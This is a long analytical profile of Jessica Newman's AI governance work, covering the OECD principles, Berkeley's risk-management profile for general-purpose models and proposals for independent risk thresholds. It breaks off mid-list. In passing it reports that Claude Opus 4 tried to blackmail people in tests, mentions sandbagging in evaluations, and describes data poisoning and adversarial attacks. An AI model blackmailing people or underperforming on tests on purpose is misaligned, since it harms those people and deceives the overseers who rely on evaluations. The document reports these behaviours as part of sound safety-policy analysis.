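# Jessica Cussins Newman's AI policy work at the Future of Life Institute and UC Berkeley

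## Newman's posts at the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley

Jessica Cussins Newman researches what governments, companies and international bodies should do about artificial intelligence. In 2018 she was AI policy lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. She later became founding director of the AI Security Initiative, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. She has argued that countries should agree on principles for AI and carry them out, that developers should manage risk by written standards and decide against some releases, and that California should make the companies that build the most capable models disclose their safety practices. Her early publications are under Jessica Cussins or Jessica Cussins Newman, and her later ones are under Jessica Newman.

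### The two organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, funds other people's work on risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It also educates the public about these risks and advocates for particular policies at the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. In a job advertisement for a director of US policy, FLI traced its role in AI policy to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where it brought together AI developers and policymakers. Two years later it led the meeting at Asilomar, California, that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how to develop AI safely and for the common good.

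The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research centre in Berkeley's School of Information. It dates from 2015 and began with a gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which CLTC's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023) dates to November 2014. Much of CLTC's work has little to do with AI. Its staff write scenarios of what digital security might look like in 2025 or 2030, and students in its Citizen Clinic give free security help to nonprofits and city governments.

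### Two posts at once

Newman studied anthropology at Berkeley and public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, where she wrote a thesis on big data and predictive health. *Jessica Newman*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also lists a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2016–17 and a research post at the Center for Genetics and Society. She seems to have come to AI policy through biotechnology.

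By February 2018 Newman was writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She also compiled its public guide to AI policy around the world, which she described in *Artificial Intelligence*, an FLI podcast episode from August 2018. The guide had a map of strategies from 27 countries and six international initiatives, a list of 14 policy problems (job losses, surveillance and so on) with recommendations for each, and reading lists. She said that in most cases there were strategies and frameworks but no concrete policies yet. Kumar (2018) reports in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* that Newman testified for FLI before a California State Senate committee that month, and went to Princeton for a working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI.

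FLI gave her two titles in August 2018. The podcast host introduced her as an AI policy specialist. On August 31, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), which announced the state legislature's endorsement, quoted her as AI policy lead. Later profiles call her a "specialist" again, so the two titles probably describe one job.

The podcast host also introduced her as a research fellow at CLTC. She held the FLI and Berkeley posts at the same time for more than a year, so her ideas do not divide neatly into an FLI period and a Berkeley period. Kumar (2019), in *FLI February, 2019 Newsletter*, counted her trip to an AI governance roundtable in Dubai among FLI's activities, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* (2019) also included a talk she gave at Stanford. *Jessica Cussins*, a profile by the Organisation for Economic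 Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes her as head of the AI Security Initiative and FLI specialist at the same time, while CNAS lists the FLI post among her past ones.

### The 2018 article on malicious uses

An early piece for FLI shows the problems she was already working on. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) presented a 100-page report that 26 authors from 14 institutions had released the week before. They included people from OpenAI, the AI developer, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their work had begun with a two-day workshop in Oxford. The report covered how people could use AI to harm others deliberately, and was limited to technology that already existed or was likely to exist within five years.

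Cussins gave several reasons to expect worse attacks. AI systems are more efficient than older tools and work at a larger scale. They put distance between attacker and victim, which makes the attacker harder to identify and may make the act easier to commit. AI systems are also new targets. An attacker can put bad examples into the data a system learns from (data poisoning) or craft an input that causes a trained system to make a mistake (an adversarial example). She concluded that AI-enabled attacks would outpace traditional cyberattacks, but the article gave no figures to support this forecast.

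The report divided the threats into digital security (mostly cyberattacks), physical security (attacks with drones and other machines) and political security (including surveillance, propaganda and doctored video). In one scenario, someone turns a commercial cleaning robot into an untraceable bomb, which led Cussins to suggest that governments might require owners to register robots.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse. It also recommended that researchers take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends, let that affect what they choose to study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The other two recommendations were to borrow methods from fields with more experience of the problem, especially computer security, and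 to bring a wider range of people into the discussion. Cussins listed some methods worth borrowing, including responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities and red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. She also mentioned regulation of hardware, a ban on selling lethal autonomous weapons, and certificates of authenticity for images and video.

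As Cussins acknowledged, the authors meant their four recommendations to identify areas for further investigation, so the recommendations set no requirements or deadlines, and nobody would check whether they were followed. Much of the later Berkeley work reads as an attempt to fill that gap. Some subjects carry over. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* lists vulnerabilities in AI systems, automated cyberattacks and disinformation among the AI Security Initiative's research topics. The advice to import methods from computer security reappears as written procedures for managing AI risk. The call for research on how openly to publish AI work anticipates Newman's later argument for refusing some releases.

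### The AI Security Initiative

The Initiative started in 2019. UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, a job advertisement from 2026, describes a group that researches how to anticipate and measure the risks of AI and writes guidance for developers, users, researchers and policymakers on managing those risks. The group also runs workshops and sends comments to standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks.

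The Initiative has produced reports and worked for particular governments. In 2020, according to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Newman published *Decision Points in AI Governance*, an analysis of 35 efforts to turn AI principles into practice. The same year, Will Hunt, a graduate student, interviewed aviation experts to find out whether competition was pushing that industry to adopt AI with too little care. The Initiative also began a year of work with the California Department of Technology on AI tools in state agencies, including the one that issues driving licences. According to the Center's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), Newman and Anthony Barrett, a specialist in AI standards, advised NIST on its framework while NIST was developing it.

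Two longer documents followed in 2023. Newman's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* is a companion to the NIST framework. Barrett led the writing of a set of risk-management practices for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. NIST put the taxonomy in its online resource centre, and the OECD put the risk-management practices in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also reported that several companies and government agencies had built the taxonomy into their procedures, but it did not name them. The listings are evidence that officials found the documents useful enough to list. It is harder to tell whether any developer behaved differently as a result.

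Newman has written for these bodies and worked inside some of them. She has sat on two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles were the first that governments agreed on together.

### The AI Policy Hub and FLI's money

In 2022 the Initiative set up the AI Policy Hub, a training programme for Berkeley graduate students who wanted to work on AI policy. Its partner was the policy lab that Brandie Nonnecke then directed at CITRIS, a University of California technology research institute. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* reports three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist in the first cohort, studied whether recommender systems designed to keep users engaged over the long term have an incentive to manipulate them. Angela Jin, also in the first cohort, worked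 on ways for defence lawyers to test the statistical software that produces evidence in criminal trials. The second cohort's projects included methods to prevent deception by language models, and proofs of a system's fairness that any member of the public could verify.

FLI helped pay for the Hub, and CLTC thanked FLI as a funder in both 2022 and 2023, so Newman's former employer was supporting a programme that she directed. In 2025 FLI also appointed her to the panel of experts that graded AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). These ties are no reason to think the Berkeley work is wrong, but agreement between FLI and the Initiative should not count as independent confirmation. CLTC has also taken money from companies with an interest on the other side, including Facebook and Microsoft in 2020 and Google, for its cybersecurity clinics, in 2023.

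### The change of director

Newman was a research fellow at the Initiative in 2020 and its program director by 2022. In July 2025, FLI described her as the Initiative's founding director. Berkeley then advertised the director's job, with a first review of applications on 17 March 2026. By August 2026, Nada Madkour's Substack profile listed her as the Initiative's director. Madkour, who has a doctorate in cybersecurity, had already worked at the Initiative. Her Tech Policy Press profile lists her as a research fellow there and a senior researcher on AI standards.

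Some profiles, including those at CNAS and Tech Policy Press, still name Newman as director. They are most likely out of date, since Madkour's statement is first-hand and consistent with the advertisement. Neither profile lists a later post for Newman. "Founding director" is still correct, regardless of her current post.

### Principles, standards and laws

Newman's three positions involve principles, standards and laws, which constrain companies to very different degrees. An AI principle is a short statement of a goal, such as that AI systems should be safe, and is not legally binding. A risk-management standard is a written procedure for achieving such a goal. It might specify which dangers a company should test for before it releases a model, how to record the results, and who can stop the release if the results are bad. Adopting a standard is generally voluntary, but once a company claims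 to follow one, outsiders can compare its conduct with the standard's requirements, which is hardly possible with "AI should be safe". A law can compel a company to act and penalise it if it does not.

A text's content and legal form matter more here than who issues it. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, but its resolution only expressed support for them as "guiding values", in the words of CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018). FLI was delighted with the vote, but said in its announcement that the principles create no enforceable rules.

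Newman already took this view in the 2018 podcast. She called shared norms an important first step, but said they also need monitoring and accountability to keep them from disappearing "into the ether". She cited Google's AI principles as an example that had some effect. Google issued them in response to employee protests against Project Maven, its work for the US military, and promised not to renew the contract or pursue autonomous weapons. The promise was voluntary, so Google could withdraw it. Newman wanted outside checks as well, pointing out that a handful of companies were making most of the major advances and that the principles they wrote for themselves left some issues out.

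The other guest, Allan Dafoe, who directed a research programme on AI governance at Oxford, was warier of laws. He thought regulation was sometimes essential, but that it is hard to forecast the next generation of a technology, and a rule written for the current one may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Newman disputed the idea that technology advances while government lags behind. She said that people do AI research inside institutions and make political and ethical choices as they design a system, so policy can enter at that stage. This is a fair reply to the idea that policy must always come late, but it does less to address Dafoe's worry that a particular rule will become outdated. That worry applies to detailed standards too, though revising a voluntary standard is usually faster than amending a statute.

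She also raised government purchasing as an option that needs no general regulation. Governments can write requirements into the terms on which they buy AI systems. Suppliers must then meet those requirements to win the contract, even though no law imposes them on other companies.

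## Shared international principles and how to carry them out

In February 2019 Newman published *Toward AI Security*, a comparison of ten countries' AI strategies. Over the next fifteen months she built on it to argue that countries compete over the norms for AI (shared expectations about what people may build and how they may use it) as well as over the technology. She argued that if countries agree on principles and set up institutions to carry them out, they have less reason to undercut each other's standards.

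### What ten national strategies left out

Five of the ten countries were in East, South or Southeast Asia (China, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore). The others were the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Newman also drew on data from 27 countries with AI plans. These are probably the same 27 as in her guide for FLI.

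She presented the results as an "AI Map" showing which of twenty threats and opportunities each government treated as a priority. At most two strategies dealt explicitly with inequality, human rights or disinformation, she wrote in *The new AI competition is over norms*, an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Only half gave priority to the safety of AI systems. The United States stood out for addressing few of AI's effects on society. Governments also shared some goals, and even the United States and China both wanted international collaboration, reliable systems and responsible military use of AI.

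The map records only what governments wrote. A country with strong human rights law may see no need to repeat it in an AI strategy, and two rivals can both favour "responsible" military AI while meaning quite different things by it. The study is therefore good evidence of what governments thought worth mentioning in 2018, but weaker evidence that they were ready to cooperate.

Newman repeated her advice on government purchasing and added that research grants could carry safety and ethics criteria too. She also recommended that governments coordinate early, before "lock-in" makes agreement harder. Once countries have built systems and institutions around different rules, changing them is expensive.

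She thought that a major power that sets a standard on an ethical question can make it the default for the world. Her example, in The Hill, was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had affected companies far outside Europe. She wanted the United States to offer its own vision, with a plan for achieving it. But the GDPR is a law with heavy fines, so the example shows that binding rules can spread and doesn't establish whether principles can do the same.

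### The OECD AI Principles

On 22 May 2019, ministers meeting at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles. The 42 signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities had met four times to help prepare the principles.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI:

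- AI should serve inclusive growth, well-being and sustainable development.
- Developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should disclose enough for people to understand a system's output and, if it harms them, to challenge it.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- The organisations behind them should be accountable for their proper functioning.

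The second part has five recommendations for governments: to invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules so that trustworthy systems can move from research into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards. Qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful" appear throughout the text.

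A week later, Newman gave three reasons to take the document seriously in *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, also in The Hill. First, it had united countries across regions, including the United States, when many governments were wary of international agreements. Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to President Trump, called it "a historic step". Second, it put human rights and democratic values at the centre of AI policy. Third, it was broader and more forward-looking than most national strategies, providing for continued assessment of risks that nobody had yet foreseen.

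At the end of the article, Newman explained how the principles could change companies' behavior through national policies and technical standards. Even if only a few of the most powerful OECD countries turned the principles into national policy, she wrote, they might have enough influence over multinational companies to set a standard for everyone. She also expected NIST, the US standards agency, to use the principles to guide the technical standards it was planning.

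### The case against non-binding principles

Critics reply that a government gives up nothing by signing. An OECD recommendation is a "political commitment". The OECD expects signatories to do their best but cannot penalise them. The text also does not explicitly provide for compliance or oversight, as JD Supra's *AI Watch* points out, so a company's obligations depend on how each state implements it. The wording is broad enough to fit very different policies, which may be why 42 governments could agree on it.

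Companies that want to comply get little help. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes how units of a single company can interpret "fairness" or "transparency" differently, depending on their region and industry. Signing can even do harm. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, a public commitment may make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. If politicians are misled, they have less reason to pass a law.

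The dispute is about whether agreed wording changes what governments and companies do. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the OECD had never adopted its principles, so the next best test is whether the wording appeared in laws, procedures and decisions, and whether it still constrained anyone once it became inconvenient.

### *Decision Points in AI Governance*

Newman largely accepted that principles do little by themselves. Her May 2020 report, *Decision Points in AI Governance*, was about what has to come after them. *Operationalising AI ethics*, a legal blog post that quotes the report at length (barnoldlaw, 2020), includes its account of three stages since 2016. First, governments, companies and civil society groups published principles and strategies, at least 84 of them by September 2019. From about 2018, researchers compared these documents and found growing agreement on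 themes such as privacy, accountability and safety. From 2019, organisations began building tools and institutions to put the principles into practice, and there was much less agreement at this stage.

She catalogued 35 such efforts and examined three in depth, choosing them for their scope, scale and novelty. She also interviewed leaders at each organisation, including OECD staff and Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz. The interviews gave her previously unpublished material, but they also meant that much of the evidence came from people with a stake in the projects.

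She again gave lock-in as the reason for urgency, expecting the first attempts to have an outsized influence because later ones would copy their technology, organisation and rules. She also wrote that, even without a law, companies that strayed from their stated intentions might face a backlash from employees, users and the public.

### Microsoft's AETHER committee

Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded the AETHER (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee in 2016 to advise the company's leaders on AI. It brought staff from across the company into seven working groups. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that employees could raise concerns through a service called Ask-AETHER, and that the committee's reports went to senior management. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the committee helped shape Microsoft's internal policy on defence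 contracts and its position on facial recognition in a US prison. Newman concluded that an ethics committee needs executive backing, participation by ordinary staff, and people from several disciplines.

The obvious test was the US Defense Department's $10 billion cloud computing contract, which Microsoft won in 2019. The company told critics that its principles allowed military work if the system was safe, reliable and accountable. AETHER never published an objection, though Wright reports that it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. AETHER gives its advice in private, so outsiders can hardly judge the committee's work.

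Microsoft has since put part of that advice into practice. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, the committee helped create an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, which took over its reviews of "sensitive uses". A project needs such a review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of causing serious injury, affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restricting human rights. Some reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit deals. The Office also wrote a Responsible AI Standard, which converts the company's six principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures come from the company, and they show that reviews take place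 but not how often they stop anything. Even so, this is a fairly good example of principles being backed by the kind of procedures that Newman said they needed.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020. In *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, Mackie (2023) cites the newsletter Platformer and attributes the decision largely to pressure from top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, but current and former employees told Platformer, for *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, that nobody was now dedicated to tying the principles closely to product design.

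In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) hired an outside law firm to review the allegations and noted that its terms of service prohibit such use. The following month, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had by then lost their jobs or been arrested after protests over the company's role in the war. Newman's prediction of a backlash holds up well here, but journalists prompted the review, and Microsoft was enforcing a contract term.

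### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user gave it, in stages over nine months of 2019, with smaller versions first. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). A staged release gives a developer time to watch for misuse of a weaker version and everyone else time to prepare for the stronger one. Newman drew lessons from the release about modelling threats in advance, documenting a system's risks, and keeping in touch with its users.

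Some researchers called the release a publicity stunt, or a betrayal of peer review, because other scientists could not properly evaluate a model they did not have. Delaying a release also delays its benefits. After the full release, a doctor at Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, work that could have been done months earlier. Newman still thought OpenAI deserved credit for encouraging developers to consider the consequences of a release when few did so publicly. In 2020 NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, began requiring authors to discuss their work's effects on society.

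The habit of documenting risks has not taken hold as firmly as that suggested. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, AI developers' average score on an index of how much they disclose about their models rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. There were large gaps on training data, computing resources and effects after release. Almost all leading developers publish the results of capability tests, but results on safety and fairness remain sparse. Study before release has continued in private, and AETHER's experts examined GPT-4 months before the public could use it. Policy discussion has moved towards risk thresholds, which are levels of danger set in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

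### The OECD AI Policy Observatory and the G20

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020 to help countries carry out the principles. It publishes practical guidance, keeps a database of national policies, measures AI development and brings officials together with outside experts. Newman, who has sat on OECD expert groups, saw it as a counterweight to "AI nationalism", in which each country pursues AI alone and for its own advantage.

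In *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020), she told Global Government Forum that intense competition could encourage some countries to cut corners on safety and accountability. She said global standards would then have less influence, and distrust could contribute to the weaponisation of AI. Shared principles might help if each government could count on the others to follow them. The Observatory can provide only part of that assurance because its database depends on what countries choose to share.

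Reaching agreement also took a lot of diplomacy. Newman credited governments that had championed the principles for years, particularly Japan, and said the G20 would not have endorsed matching principles at its Osaka summit in June 2019 without Japan's leadership. That endorsement extended the wording to countries outside the OECD, such as China. She acknowledged that countries with different political and economic systems would implement the principles differently. She hoped governments would use them first in their strategies and purchasing rules, then in international standards, and eventually in regulation and international law against unacceptable uses.

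The Observatory has grown, and its policy database covers almost 70 countries. In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate intergovernmental group, and the combined body had 46 member countries by February 2026. That month the OECD (2026) published an index to track progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index focuses on the OECD's five policy recommendations to governments rather than the five principles about how AI systems and their makers should behave. The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk.

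### What governments did with the wording

The OECD's own 2024 review concluded that the principles were a useful reference for national policy and that signatories were implementing them. By May 2023, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles. This is weak evidence of influence, because principles this broad would fit many policies that governments had planned anyway. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* went further, finding that only these principles, out of hundreds of ethical frameworks, had significantly shaped what national governments do, though the Center's founder, Marc Rotenberg, helped draft them.

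The influence of definitions is easier to trace. Garcia, Tursman and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026*, trace the OECD's definition of an "AI system" to the Colorado AI Act, a binding state law, although a definition settles what a law covers and not what it requires.

Newman's advice on purchasing has had a mixed reception. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that OECD countries tend to do better at strategies and policy frameworks than at implementation and monitoring. According to isoclivecivic's summary of the same OECD study, *OECD*, only slightly more than half of these countries have guidance on buying AI, and 28% systematically evaluate the results of using it in government.

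The strongest challenge to shared principles has since come from the United States. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US official who had hailed the OECD principles in 2019, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). He dismissed international efforts that are "purely symbolic", but he also objected that shared rules could do too much. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. In *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called the past year's change in US strategy the sharpest reversal they had seen in five years of rating countries.

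The United States did sign the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and the rest of the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may still accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. A critic would say that the United States signed because doing so committed it to nothing. Either way, Newman had counted on powerful countries to give the 2019 principles force, and the principles did not keep the United States, their most powerful supporter, from changing course.

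Her warning about AI nationalism looks sound in retrospect. Governments acted on AI in 2025 "but not in the same direction", according to the introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, and national sovereignty over AI became a central aim. The principles and the Observatory did not prevent this, and there is no good way to tell whether they slowed it.

### What companies cite, and what binding rules add

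In a survey for Stanford HAI, business leaders named the rules that influence their decisions about responsible AI. The share naming the OECD principles fell from 21% in 2024 to 16% in 2025. The GDPR led with 60%, and 43% named the EU's AI Act. Two voluntary standards also ranked above the principles, with 36% naming ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33% naming NIST's risk framework. Both were new options in 2025 and may have drawn some answers away from the OECD principles. The survey left out China and would not capture influence that reached companies through another document, which is how Newman expected the principles to work. Still, companies seem to pay more attention to laws and detailed procedures than to statements of goals.

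Legally binding rules can also be difficult to put into effect. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights that comes close to the international law Newman hoped for. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but that it was not yet binding in March 2026. Domestic requirements can also go unfulfilled. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, cites a review that used public records and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements.

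## Risk-management standards and when to refuse a release

Newman has also argued that developers of general-purpose AI should follow a detailed risk-management standard and withhold any model that reaches a set level of danger. A company must test a model to know whether it has reached that level, and testing achieves little if the company releases the model regardless of the results. Her team at Berkeley published a standard in 2023. By 2025 the team had turned to the question of who should set the danger level.

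### The Berkeley profile

The team started from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibility. Under "map", it works out what could go wrong with a system in its setting. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding whether to reduce, accept or avoid a risk. Because the framework applies to every kind of AI, it has little detail about any one kind, and a "profile" adds that detail.

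In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) add guidance for developers of large general-purpose models under each of the framework's subcategories. Their co-authors include Brandie Nonnecke, Nada Madkour and Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks. The team thinks these models need separate treatment because many products can depend on a single model, and because large models sometimes turn out to have abilities nobody planned. The guidance also covers models a company keeps for its own staff, since anyone with access could misuse them.

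The authors treat nine steps as the minimum:

- Before each major stage of development or release, go through the other steps and decide whether to proceed (manage).
- Take on the risk work that the developer is better placed to do than anyone who builds on its model (govern).
- Set thresholds for unacceptable risk (map).
- Identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and their likely effects, including on people's rights (map).
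- Work out whether the model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm (map).
- Have red teams probe the model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses (measure).
- Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (measure).
- Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and staged release (manage).
- Report the risks to customers, regulators and the people affected (govern).

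NIST had already advised organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Barrett and colleagues want developers to turn this advice into a written policy that sets limits in advance. For the most capable models, they suggest a margin of safety, meaning a gap between the worst failure that seems plausible and the level the company considers unacceptable. Safety engineers in other fields also use such margins.

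### Following one risk through the steps

Suppose a company training a language model wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company first lists this as a foreseeable misuse. Then it estimates how bad the result could be, and can try to put a number on it, such as possible deaths. Barrett and colleagues want developers to consider the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, especially if the harm would be irreversible, so a small chance of an epidemic may deserve more attention than a common but minor error. The company then writes down how much risk it would refuse to accept.

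For testing, Barrett and colleagues cite a guideline from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that subject experts should spend more than 100 hours working with a model to find out what it can do. They recommend bringing in an independent red team and testing the model before and after fine-tuning (further training that adjusts its behaviour), because fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses. Version 1.1 of the profile has more on "sandbagging", when a model performs worse in a test than it could. If the tests are inconclusive, the company should keep the risk on its register and return to it.

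The authors suggest increasing the computing power used to train a frontier model no more than threefold at a time and testing after each increase, to catch dangerous abilities while they are still weak. A company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once they are public. A company that plans to publish them should therefore begin with a more restricted release, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and check whether users could remove the safeguards by training the model further.

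When making the final decision, the company compares its findings with the limit it wrote down. It should not proceed if there is still a substantial chance of a catastrophe that its safeguards would not adequately prevent. If it releases the model, it should publish its findings but may leave out details that would help an attacker, especially if auditors can see those details.

However, the company chooses the limit. The profile has no figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, so a company could follow every step and still set its limit too high for any model to reach.

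### Trials and later versions

The team tried out version 1.0 on GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) rated how far each model's developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium, low, or "unclear" if they could not find enough information. They worked from public documents after the companies had finished the models, so a developer that had tested carefully but published little would get no credit for that testing.

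The trial shows that outsiders can use the profile to compare companies. To find out whether following it leads to a safer model, somebody would have to use it during development. Not every matching practice at a large company is a sign of the profile's influence, because some of its guidance was based on what OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and others were already doing.

Version 1.1 came out in January 2025, along with a separate test on newer models. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls it the first annual update, but there does not seem to have been a second. The group has since turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It published a 67-page profile for them in February 2026, with Madkour as first author and Newman as a co-author. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*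 (2026), the new profile treats guidance centred on models as inadequate for agents' risks.

### Do such procedures reduce harm?

Some critics think concentrating on models is a mistake more generally. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang argue that current risk management suits the working habits of large technology companies and does too little to reduce harm. Mulligan and Wang are at Berkeley's School of Information, which also houses Newman's former group. The essay discusses several frameworks, including NIST's and the EU's AI Act.

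Mulligan and colleagues' main reason is that harm usually comes from several causes acting together. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences for New Orleans, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but the training can become less effective over a very long conversation. Even if each company makes its own component a little safer, the people who use the whole system may be no better off. Mulligan and colleagues also doubt that companies have the independence or expertise to decide which risks matter to the public. They want the organisations that deploy AI to assess each application and involve outsiders with relevant knowledge.

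The Berkeley profile addresses some of this criticism. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to consult affected communities, plan for misuse even if their terms of service forbid it, and pay for independent audits. They also acknowledge that particular industries will need further guidance. They deliberately designed the profile to suit large companies, because only a few organisations build the largest models and they expect minimal costs for smaller firms that build on those models.

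The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. The developer of a model that could help make a biological weapon controls who gets access before release, so the model is a sensible place to intervene. With a hiring tool, much depends on the employer, and the developer's tests will miss a lot. The critics are also right that nobody has shown that the profile reduces either kind of harm.

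### "How to Say No to the Next AI Release"

In June 2025, Newman and four colleagues pointed out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) that AI companies had largely defined the existing risk thresholds themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds "with input from trusted actors". Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had since published frameworks. The authors welcomed these documents but found that they covered different risks, explained their methods poorly and involved no real accountability to outsiders.

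They then argued that models were nearing the thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model had tried to blackmail people in tests and substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic did not consider these major new risks, but it added stricter security measures. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. They also cited a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding security flaws.

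This is good evidence that the companies were concerned, but it is less clear how close the danger was. An early warning is meant to come before a model is dangerous, and blackmail in a test shows how a model may behave rather than what it can help an attacker do. Nearly all the information came from the companies. That supports the paper's complaint, since outsiders had little else to go on, but it also makes the claim about timing hard to check.

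They then compared AI with food and medicines, whose manufacturers are not the only judges of whether their products are safe. They wanted governments, universities, standards bodies and civil society groups to help choose the thresholds, check whether models had reached them and warn when a model was close. Government AI safety institutes already tested models, but the authors wanted independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well. They did not count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding.

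Newman and colleagues concluded that a developer's plans for a model nearing such a threshold must include the option of not releasing it. They did not argue that Anthropic or Google should have withheld either model. They also did not specify which body could overrule a company, or what would happen if the independent groups disagreed.

### What level of risk is intolerable?

The article drew on *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Initiative had published in March 2025. The paper followed a meeting in Berkeley and an online workshop in late 2024, with participants from companies, universities, civil society and government. In the paper, an intolerable risk is a severe risk that a developer has not adequately reduced.

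As Newman and colleagues summarise it, the paper recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk:

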